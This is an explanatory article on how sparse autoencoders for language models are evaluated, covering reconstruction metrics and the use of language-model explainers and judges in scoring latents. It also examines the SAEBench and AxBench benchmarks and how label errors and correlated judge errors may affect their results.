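# Language-model labels in the evaluation of sparse autoencoders, and the alternatives to them

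## Sparse autoencoders and the problem of scoring them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few components from a large set, and researchers hope that each component will represent something a person can name. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by breaking its internal computation into parts. Among the early papers, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer language model, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small multi-layer models. Researchers later applied SAEs to larger models, including Anthropic's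 Claude 3 Sonnet. They have also proposed many SAE designs, but they have no agreed measure of quality for choosing among them. Much of the evidence they use comes from other language models, which describe the components and then grade the descriptions.

### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. In Pythia-70M, this vector has 512 entries. Many entries respond to several unrelated properties of the text. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that the model represents more properties than the vector has entries by giving each property a direction in the 512-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the properties are present at any one token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE)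 is a tool for finding these directions.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the standard form. For an activation vector x, with slightly simplified letters, it is:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix E, adds a vector b, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero. The second line is the decoder, which turns h into x̂, an approximation of x. The vector h is much longer than x. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave their SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B 73,728 entries, 32 times the length of the activations. Each entry of h corresponds to one latent, the unit of an SAE, and each latent has a direction, which is one column of D.

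Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by λ, which pushes the SAE to use few latents at a time. Researchers hold the columns of D at a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the second term by shrinking every latent activation and lengthening the columns to match, without making the latents any sparser. Some later designs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the k largest latent activations and zeroes the rest. Papers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

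A latent therefore has an activation, which measures how much of the latent is present on a token, and a direction, which Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* is what the latent writes back into the model. For example, latent 556 in one of Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs activates mostly on apostrophes, especially when the activation is strong, and more weakly on other punctuation. When the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the model's activations, the prediction that dropped most was the token "s", as one would expect after the apostrophe in "let's" or in a possessive. They picked this latent because it is clear, but labeling it still takes some care. Two other latents in their study also activate on apostrophes, one in words like "we'll" and one in words like "don't", so the label "apostrophes" would not distinguish the three.

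### Why reconstruction and sparsity leave the question open

The two terms of the loss pull against each other, since an SAE that may use more latents per token can reconstruct more accurately. Researchers therefore compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct at a given L0. One measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that x̂ captures. Another is loss recovered. For this the researchers put x̂ in place of x inside the running model, let it go on predicting the next token, and compute

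(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

where H is the model's ordinary prediction error, H* its error with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ its error when they set x to zero. A score of 1 means that the swap did no damage. All of this is cheap, and nobody has to interpret anything.

Karvonen and colleagues call good performance on sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient". They imagine an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1, which could hold a separate latent for every activation vector, each with a copy of that vector as its direction. Its reconstruction would be perfect and its sparsity could not be improved, but it would be a lookup table, without showing what any two vectors have in common.

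Real SAEs are finite, so the thought experiment might not apply to them. Korznikov and colleagues checked this with artificial data whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, built each data point from about 20 of them, and trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. In the more realistic version, where some directions occur far more often than others, all four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent. SAEs with the same reconstruction score therefore differed about fivefold in their recovery of the true directions, which the score is supposed to reflect. The directions in this data occur independently of each other, unlike the properties of real text, but Korznikov and colleagues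 expect that correlations would only make recovery harder.

On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a fully trained JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.85. An SAE whose decoder directions were frozen at random values while the rest was trained still reached 0.58. When the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, the result was 0.79. That 0.79 is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the constraint lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning in a space of more than two thousand dimensions. The 0.58 is harder to dismiss, but it is also much lower.

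With artificial data, researchers can score an SAE by counting how many of the known directions it recovers. They cannot do this for a real language model because they do not know which features the model uses, how many there are, or how finely to divide them. Zhang and Wang add that the field never settled what a correct set of features should contain. The original aim was for each latent to stand for one concept, which is a property of single latents, whereas reconstruction error is a property of the whole set. They propose five requirements: one concept per latent, one latent per concept, no concept missing, no latent unused, and few latents active at once. Reconstruction error bears on whether concepts are missing, and L0 counts the active latents, but a separate measure is needed to tell whether a given latent stands for one concept, or for any concept at all.

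### The usual remedy

People can interpret individual latents by hand, but not tens of thousands of them. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced an automated method for individual neurons, which Cunningham and colleagues then applied to SAEs. One language model, the explainer, reads passages on which a latent is active and writes a short explanation, or label. A second, the judge, uses only the label and some new text to predict where the latent will be active. The latent's automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match its actual activity. For the first five latents of one SAE, Cunningham and colleagues report scores from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for a label that combines the number 5 with a weaker response to personal names. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in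 Large Language Models* (2024) applied the method to millions of latents. There are several ways to run the prediction step, and they give high scores to different labels.

### Where language-model output can enter a score

The judge relies on the explainer's label, so a latent with a clear meaning and a poor label will score badly. The label depends on the passages the explainer saw, which are often the ones with the strongest activations. Anthropic found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and its *Golden Gate Claude* reports that increasing the latent's activation made the model's answers drift towards the bridge. But *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objected to naming the latent after the bridge, because the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time that the latent is active.

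Language models also judge the explanations, in ways that vary more than the shared name "interpretability score" suggests. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, uses separate models as explainer and judge. SAEBench uses one model for both jobs, as does *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of SAEs on text-diffusion models, in which GPT-4o-mini writes an explanation and then uses it to predict activations. All three check the judge's predictions against recorded activations. *ScopeSAE* (2026) skips this check and has GPT-4o read the passages that activate a latent most strongly, describe the latent, classify what triggers it and assign the final score under a rubric. As a safeguard, it compares GPT-4o's annotations with those of people.

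A language model's output can also determine what gets tested. Some benchmarks check whether an SAE has a latent for each concept on a list, which a language model may have written. A researcher may also search the labels for a topic and experiment only on the matching latents, which excludes any relevant latent whose label fails to mention the topic.

Language models can also write the test texts. One of the two scores in *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses steering, which means amplifying a latent while the studied model generates text. The experimenters do the same with two randomly chosen latents, shuffle the three sets of text, and ask a language-model judge which set fits the explanation. A random guess would be right a third of the time. Language models therefore produce the explanation, the text and the verdict.

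Language-model labels are hardest to notice when they are used for calibration. Suppose someone wants a formula that needs only the activations, tries a dozen candidates, and keeps the one that agrees best with a language-model judge's scores on a sample of latents. The formula then runs without a language model, but it will still tend to score latents as the judge would, including where the judge is wrong.

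Reliance on a language model is hidden when someone reading the final number would not notice it. A chart headed "automated interpretability" makes the reliance fairly clear, at least to people in the field. It is harder to see in a classifier's accuracy on passages that a language model wrote or labelled, or in the output of a fitted formula, because both look like plain measurements. The terms "explanation-free" and "judge-free" can also obscure it. An explanation-free score needs no written label, but may still use a language model as the judge. A judge-free score uses no model to grade or predict, but its data may still come from one.

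### Why the reliance matters

There is reason to think that the explainer and the judge make related mistakes, which would make the judge less likely to catch the explainer's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

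Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among current judges. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and by the paper's formula the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Frontier judges from different companies had errors about as correlated as those of Gemini models with one another, so changing provider made almost no difference. Pairing a frontier judge with a small open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small judge was right only about two-thirds of the time.

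Neither study looked at latents, so applying their figures to SAE scores is partly guesswork. Shared error could raise or lower a score. An explainer might write a vague label and a similar judge might read the same unstated detail into it, making its predictions better than any human reader of the label could manage. Or both might miss the same pattern, so that a latent that follows it consistently would score as noise. This might happen with patterns that depend on the next or previous token, which Cunningham and colleagues say language models of the time sometimes struggled with.

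Scores also depend on the judge. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) recomputed stored results for the same 50 latents of GPT-2 small and got 0.790 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 0.841 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.858 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5. However, when *C²R* replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. These findings are compatible because a new judge can raise or lower every score while largely preserving their order. The difference between a score of 0.84 in one paper and 0.79 in another may therefore come entirely from the choice of judge. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) kept the judge fixed and varied the text corpus, the sample of examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. Together these accounted for more of the variation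 in scores than the design of the SAE did.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it eventually wanted to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems such as dishonesty, before and after deployment. The last concern is that the latents useful for this work may well be the ones that other language models misread, which is where a score that depends on such models is weakest. The scoring is not entirely circular, because a judge need not be the model under study and its predictions usually have to fit real activations. How much protection this gives is an empirical question, and an early result was discouraging. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) took GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and treated each as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high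 error rates.

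## How a language model scores a latent

The scoring method determines what the judge predicts from an explanation. In simulation, it predicts the latent's activation on each token. In detection, it decides whether a whole passage activates the latent, and in fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the explanation. Researchers also choose the test passages, and two scores from the same method may not be comparable if the passages differ.

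### Simulation

OpenAI's 2023 method for neurons used simulation, with GPT-4 as both explainer and judge. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list with one token and its activation per line. GPT-4 then wrote a short explanation.

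The judge then received the explanation and a new excerpt without its activations, and predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for each token. Because a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, the team could read off the probability of each number from 0 to 10 and use the weighted average instead of the most likely number. If the judge gave 0 a probability of 0.5, 4 a probability of 0.3 and 8 a probability of 0.2, the simulated activation would be 2.8.

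The score is the Pearson correlation between simulated and true activations:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

Here sᵢ is the simulated activation on token i, aᵢ is the true one, and s̄ and ā are their averages over all the test tokens. The score is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the true ones, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Stretching or shifting the scale of the simulated activations doesn't change the score, so the judge's numbers need not match the neuron's units. The score is undefined for a neuron whose activation is zero on every test token, because the second sum under the root is then zero.

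Most latents are inactive on nearly all tokens, so r depends mainly on whether the judge marks the right tokens as active. Recall is the share of active tokens that the judge marks, and precision is the share of marked tokens that are really active. If a latent is active on only a few tokens in a long text, and always equally strongly, r is roughly the square root of precision times recall. For such a latent, r is about 0.71 if the judge marks all the active tokens plus an equal number of inactive ones, or if it marks half the active tokens and no others.

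Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their seminar notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that neurons are active so rarely that a small random sample of excerpts is unlikely to be representative, even though random excerpts would give the fairest picture of a neuron's ordinary behavior. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, and no short explanation could cover them all. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of random excerpts and those that activate the neuron most.

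Most explanations still scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht give an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. OpenAI found that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had explanations scoring at least 0.8. OpenAI took such a score to mean that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior, which is a narrower claim than accounting for the neuron's behavior as a whole.

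### Simulation applied to SAEs

Cunningham and colleagues followed this procedure closely when they scored the latents of their SAEs. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and rescaled each latent's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the latent's activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. They used GPT-3.5 for this step because OpenAI's public interface returned the necessary probabilities for that model but not for GPT-4.

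The researchers skipped any latent whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments, so their average scores exclude the latents that activate most rarely. They also required the random fragments to contain some variation in activation, so they never showed the judge a fragment on which the latent was inactive throughout.

By this measure, SAE latents in the early layers of Pythia-70M were much easier to explain than the model's individual activation entries, random directions, or the components found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth: in layer 4 the latents did about as well as independent component analysis, and in the final layer they were hardly better than the alternatives.

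Mixing strong and random fragments may make the task easy, because the judge can do well just by telling the two apart. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recomputed the scores on random fragments alone. The scores fell considerably, as they had for OpenAI's neurons, but the SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives, most clearly in the early layers.

The fall has two possible causes. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a typical latent has a few very strong activations and many weak ones, so a sample of 640 tokens will probably miss the strong ones and underestimate the true correlation. But GPT-4 also wrote each explanation from the strongest fragments, so it may have been wrong about the weak activations. The experiment cannot distinguish between these causes. The comparison with the other methods is more reliable because the same test was used for all of them, and the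 small sample probably lowered the scores of the SAE latents most, since they are active less often.

### Detection and fuzzing

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published a blog post that proposed two simpler tasks, partly because it thought simulation too lenient towards broad explanations. Its example was a latent that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If an explainer described this latent as active on "stop", a judge using that explanation would mark every "stop" and could still achieve a high correlation. The formula penalizes false alarms, but the test passages would offer few chances for them, because passages chosen for activating the latent rarely contain phrases like "bus stop".

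*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* developed the two tasks further. It treats an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier that should separate text that activates the latent from text that does not. The paper argues that this loses little information, because a latent is inactive almost everywhere and most of the variation in its activations lies in whether it is active at all.

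In detection, the judge reads the explanation and five shuffled passages, then returns a list with a 1 for each passage it predicts will activate the latent and a 0 for each of the others. The prompt includes solved examples. In one, the explanation says the latent responds to the tight end position in American football, and the correct answer is 1 for a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and 0 for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The judge does not have to identify which word activates the latent. For the main comparisons, the researchers tested each latent on 100 passages that activated it and 100 that did not. They took ten of the activating passages from each tenth of the latent's activation range, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones.

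Fuzzing marks some of the tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the explanation. In EleutherAI's version, all 70 test passages activate the latent, so recognizing the kind of passage that activates it doesn't help the judge. Fifty passages have marks on the tokens where the latent is active, and 20 have marks on randomly chosen tokens where it is not.

Different scoring tasks can give very different results for the same latent. One latent in the paper was explained as verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the judge readily accepted a marked "is", but only 0.43 on detection, because the explanation was too vague to show which passages would activate it. Another latent, explained as web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the judge could recognize a marked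 address but could not predict which parts of it would activate the latent.

Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Which of two SAEs looks better might therefore depend on the scoring task, and the researchers recommend using more than one.

The new tasks are also much cheaper. The paper gives these estimates for scoring with 100 passages per latent and Llama 70B as the judge:

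| Method | Input tokens per latent | Output tokens per latent | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 |

For detection and fuzzing, the judge writes one digit per passage and can handle several passages in one prompt. Simulation needs a prediction for every token. The judge can make all these predictions in a single pass, but only if the researcher can see its probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which the companies behind the best closed models did not provide. Otherwise, the judge has to generate the predictions one after another, which costs about 30 times as much as detection or fuzzing.

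These estimates don't include the discounts that providers may give for repeated prompt text. Without the repeated text, fuzzing needs about 5,400 input tokens per latent and all-at-once simulation needs 17,400, so the gap would be closer to threefold. But simulation seems to need a stronger judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores than Llama 70B for the same explanations, while the two models' fuzzing and detection scores had similar distributions. The researchers therefore suggest comparing fuzzing by Llama with simulation by Claude, which costs $31,500 even with the all-at-once method.

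### SAEBench's protocol and its floor

SAEBench uses a form of detection, and Karvonen and colleagues cite the earlier finding that such judgments correlate with human ones. For each SAE they sample 1,000 latents, leaving out dead latents, which are never active. They record activations on 2 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, in passages of 128 tokens. The model gpt-4o-mini writes an explanation from passages with the highest activations and from others that the benchmark draws with probability proportional to their activation. The test for each latent has 14 passages:

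- 10 random passages
- 2 passages with the highest activations
- 2 passages drawn with probability proportional to activation

The benchmark shuffles the passages, and gpt-4o-mini uses the explanation to predict which of them activate the latent. The score is the share of the 14 passages that the model classifies correctly.

Suppose the latent does not activate on any of the ten random passages. A judge that always answers "no" is then right on those ten and wrong on the other four, for an accuracy of 10/14, or 0.714. A score of 0.75 on this test is therefore only slightly better than a judge can do without reading the explanation.

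The figure of 0.714 is correct only if none of the random passages activate the latent, and some will. In an SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20, the average latent is active on about one token in 3,250. If activations were independent, about 4% of 128-token passages would contain one, and the always-"no" judge would score 0.69 on average. With an L0 of 100, those figures would be 18% and 0.59. Real activations cluster, so the true percentages of passages are lower. Still, this judge's score may differ somewhat between SAEs in the same benchmark, and Karvonen and colleagues compare SAEs with L0 values from 20 to 1,000.

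Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) use a more balanced test in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time, in the hope that each neuron would specialize. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the passages that activated it most strongly, then classified 20 new passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Guessing at random or always giving the same answer scores 0.5. The sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, and those of an ordinary model with the same prediction error scored 0.605.

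The paper calls this a 43% improvement, but the percentage depends on where the scale starts. The scores are 0.366 and 0.105 above chance, a ratio of about 3.5. The sparse model's neurons score 73% of the way from chance to perfect. An SAE would need to score 0.92 on SAEBench to be the same share of the way from 0.714 to perfect.

Converting scores in this way corrects for the floor, but the mix of passages can still change which explanation scores higher. Suppose that with a narrow explanation the judge recognizes 60% of active passages and rejects 95% of silent ones, while with a broad explanation it recognizes 95% and rejects 60%. With ten passages of each kind, both explanations score 0.775. With SAEBench's mix of four active and ten silent passages, the narrow explanation scores 0.85 and the broad one 0.70, which is less than a judge that always answers "no" would get. This mix therefore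 penalizes broad explanations more than narrow ones.

Balanced accuracy corrects for an uneven mix of active and silent passages. It averages the judge's accuracy on the two kinds, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 whatever the mix. EleutherAI used it because its tests were uneven too. In its fuzzing test, 50 of the 70 passages had correct marks, so a judge that accepted everything would have had a plain accuracy of 0.714, coincidentally the same figure as SAEBench's. EleutherAI found that its judge, Llama-3 70B, did completely fail to reject the wrongly marked passages.

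A single latent's score is noisy because it is based on few passages. With 14 passages, the score moves in steps of 0.07, and a latent with a true accuracy of 0.85 will typically score about 0.1 too high or too low by chance. Averaging the scores of 1,000 latents from an SAE removes most of this noise, but it still affects the results when a researcher selects individual latents by their scores.

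### What a high score establishes

If a score is well above its floor, the explanation helps this judge predict the latent's activity on these passages beyond what the judge could predict from cues in the test items alone. But the explanation may still be too broad or too narrow.

Random passages where the latent is inactive are a weak test for explanations that are too broad. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage will usually have nothing to do with the latent's subject. Ten random passages may well not contain the word "stop", so an explanation that ignores "don't" and "won't" would then pass. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages that activate a different latent with a similar direction. The paper cites earlier work in which many explanations did not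 distinguish such latents.

As another check, EleutherAI had a language model write ten passages that should activate the latent according to its explanation. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the passages did not activate the latent. Some of these explanations probably left out necessary context, although the model may also have written poor examples.

A test with few active passages can easily miss the cases that an overly narrow explanation leaves out. If an explanation fails on a fifth of a latent's active passages, four active passages chosen at random would include none of the failures 41% of the time. SAEBench instead uses the two strongest passages available and draws the other two in proportion to activation strength, which favors strong activations. If a latent is active on 10 passages with strength 10 and on 90 passages with strength 1, such a draw picks one of the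 ten strong passages 53% of the time, although they make up only a tenth of the passages.

An explanation that fits a latent's strongest activations may not fit the rest. Given only the passages that most strongly activated one latent, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from the whole activation range, it added colloquial uses such as "buff" and the name "Buffy". On a test covering the whole range, the narrower explanation scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93.

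But more variety does not always help. For a latent about food and leftovers, the top passages led to a clear explanation with a detection score of 0.89, while the varied passages led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, though, explanations from varied passages did better, and those from top passages lost accuracy faster as activations got weaker. The researchers would have missed the difference if they had tested only on the strongest passages.

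None of the three tasks examines what the latent does inside the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on periods. It might tell the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and "active on periods" would earn the same score in both cases. The team did have a more direct test, called ablation scoring. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the researchers replace the neuron's activations in the running model with the judge's simulated ones, and compute

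1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

where D(simulated) measures how far this changes the model's predictions, and D(mean) how far they change when the neuron is instead fixed at its average activation. A score of 1 means that the simulation can stand in for the neuron without any effect on the predictions, and 0 that it does no better than the average. This was expensive, so OpenAI mostly used correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

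*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treated OpenAI's explanations as causal claims that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. It found little or no causal effect, even for the explanations with the highest confidence.

A low score is ambiguous too. One latent in Gemma 2 9B has a detection score of only 0.6, even though its effect on the output is easy to describe. It makes the model produce words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it share no simple property, except that a word about reputation is likely to come next.

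## Where language-model output enters the benchmarks

Benchmark protocols show where an SAE's score depends on a language model, but not how much harm the dependence does. SAEBench has eight metrics, and only one uses a language model to explain and judge latents. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compares SAEs with other ways of detecting concepts and controlling a model, depends on language models much more. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes two more tests, which use a judge but no written labels.

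### SAEBench, metric by metric

In the automated interpretability metric, gpt-4o-mini writes an explanation of each latent and then uses it when judging. Four other metrics use existing labelled text or spelling. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents reveal a concept, in 35 yes-or-no tasks built from biographies, product reviews, parliamentary records, computer code and news. The labels are facts such as a person's profession or a document's language. The test for feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some of its cases, needs only the first letter of each word. Targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal reuse the biographies and reviews. In both, Karvonen and colleagues set selected latents to zero and check whether this removes one concept from a classifier while leaving others intact. They choose the latents with a trained classifier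 and left out a language-model judge because of its cost and possible bias.

In two metrics, researchers use the studied model's answers to select the test items. In RAVEL, they swap latent values between two entities, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. They keep the 500 entities and 90 sentence templates on which the model is most accurate. In the unlearning metric, they suppress latents associated with dangerous biology and check that the model loses this knowledge but little other knowledge. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly before suppression in every order of the options.

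This filtering should not favor one SAE over another on the same model, because all are tested on the same items, but it makes scores for different models harder to compare. For example, only one of the existing unlearning test sets was usable with Gemma-2-2B, because the model performed too poorly on the others. Karvonen and colleagues do not say who wrote the RAVEL templates or the biology questions.

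The table shows where a language model's output enters each test, beyond the activations and predictions that the test measures.

| Test | Explains latents | Judges | Selects latents or items | Writes test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEBench: loss recovered | No | No | No | No |
| SAEBench: automated interpretability | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o-mini | No | No |
| SAEBench: sparse probing | No | No | No | No |
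| SAEBench: RAVEL | No | No | Studied model filters items | Not stated |
| SAEBench: feature absorption | No | No | No | No |
| SAEBench: unlearning | No | No | Studied model filters items | Not stated |
| SAEBench: spurious correlation removal | No | No | No | No |
| SAEBench: targeted probe perturbation | No | No | No | No |
| AxBench | Stored labels, mostly by gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o-mini, for steering | Stored labels set the concepts and the SAE latents | gpt-4o-mini, plus ordinary answers from the studied model |
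| Anthropic: contrastive test | No | Claude 3 Haiku | Model-written sentence pairs determine the latents | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Anthropic: sort test | No | Claude 3 Haiku | No | No |

Most of SAEBench therefore uses no language-model judge, although people chose the concepts. Karvonen and colleagues also do not combine the metrics into one score, so a reader who distrusts the judge can ignore the metric that depends on it and use the others.

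The choice of metric can change which SAE looks better. When researchers widened SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, automated interpretability scores generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together. Spurious correlation removal also got worse for most of the other designs. The language-model judge may not be the reason the metrics disagree, because loss recovered also improved with width and uses no judge.

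### AxBench

AxBench has two tasks. In concept detection, a method must distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. In steering, it must make a model include the concept in its answers. Wu and colleagues ran both tasks on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for which Google had released a set of SAEs called Gemma Scope.

The concepts are labels of SAE latents. In November 2024 the researchers downloaded up to 16,000 labels for each of four SAEs from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores latents with their labels and the passages that activate them most. They sampled 500 labels per layer. Some are specific, such as "Layout attributes in a UI design context", and others are very loose, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities". For each label, the benchmark evaluates the SAE using only the latent to which Neuronpedia attached that label.

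The next step was to turn each label into texts. For the positive examples, gpt-4o-mini answered an instruction and worked the concept into its answer. For the ordinary negative examples, the Gemma model answered instructions without any mention of the concept. The evaluation set also contains harder negatives, for which gpt-4o-mini listed words related to the concept, looked for an unrelated meaning of one of them, and wrote an answer using the word in that sense. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive, and about 72 evaluation examples.

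A text counts as containing the concept because a prompt asked gpt-4o-mini to include it, and the latent's activations don't affect the label. Trained methods could also gain accuracy by recognizing which model wrote a text, since gpt-4o-mini wrote all the positives in the training set and Gemma wrote all the negatives.

In the steering task, the researchers add the latent's direction to the activations while Gemma answers ten instructions. They try 14 strengths, choose the best on five instructions and report the result on the other five. For each answer, gpt-4o-mini gives 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

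score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, or zero if any of them is zero. One label was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". Asked to explain natural selection, the model steered with the SAE latent called it "a resounding success" and praised the turnout, as if reviewing an event. The judge gave this answer 1 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. An answer steered by a prompt got 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

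Detection uses no judge. Its measure is the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random positive text above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages over the four layers were:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
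| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, and ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, learns one direction for both tasks. Difference in means is much simpler. It subtracts the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive texts and uses the result as a direction. This method beat the SAE on both tasks, although the SAE steered better than a linear probe. The bag-of-words method only counts words, and its high score supports the suspicion that model-written texts are easy to tell apart by the words they contain.

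### How far wrong labels could explain the result

A wrong label puts only the SAE at a disadvantage. The other methods use prompts or training examples made from the label, so they are built around whatever it describes, but labelling an SAE's latent doesn't change it. If Neuronpedia calls a latent "web development" and it responds to something else, prompting can still produce text about web development, but the SAE can't. Wu and colleagues accept that labelling partly explains the SAEs' poor results, and say it often favors particular tokens over more abstract concepts.

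Detection seems to depend heavily on the choice of latent (last two rows of the table). Choosing the latent by its label gave a score of 0.695. Testing every latent on the training examples and keeping the one that best separated them raised the score to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the best method. Some of the gain may come from latents that recognize gpt-4o-mini's style, so it is an upper estimate of what better labels would achieve.

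The same change did not improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. A latent that detects a concept well may not make the model produce it. A label can therefore fail by misdescribing the text that activates the latent, or by describing that text correctly but poorly predicting the latent's effect on the output. Better descriptions of activating text would fix only the first problem.

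Mislabelling would have to affect most of the labels to account for the steering results. Suppose a fraction p of the labels correctly describe what their latents do to the output, and the latents with wrong labels score zero. The correctly labelled latents would then average 0.165/p. They would match LoRA if 27% of the labels were correct, and would match prompting if 18% were.

Error rates of that size are possible. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) reports a hand check of 200 random latents from an SAE for the newer Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the strongest activating passages had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, 22 had an inaccurate Neuronpedia label and 23 an accurate one, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label. But this SAE is much wider than those in AxBench, and the check concerned activating text, not effects on output. Mislabelled latents would also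 sometimes score above zero by luck. The arithmetic shows only that wrong labels could be a sufficient explanation.

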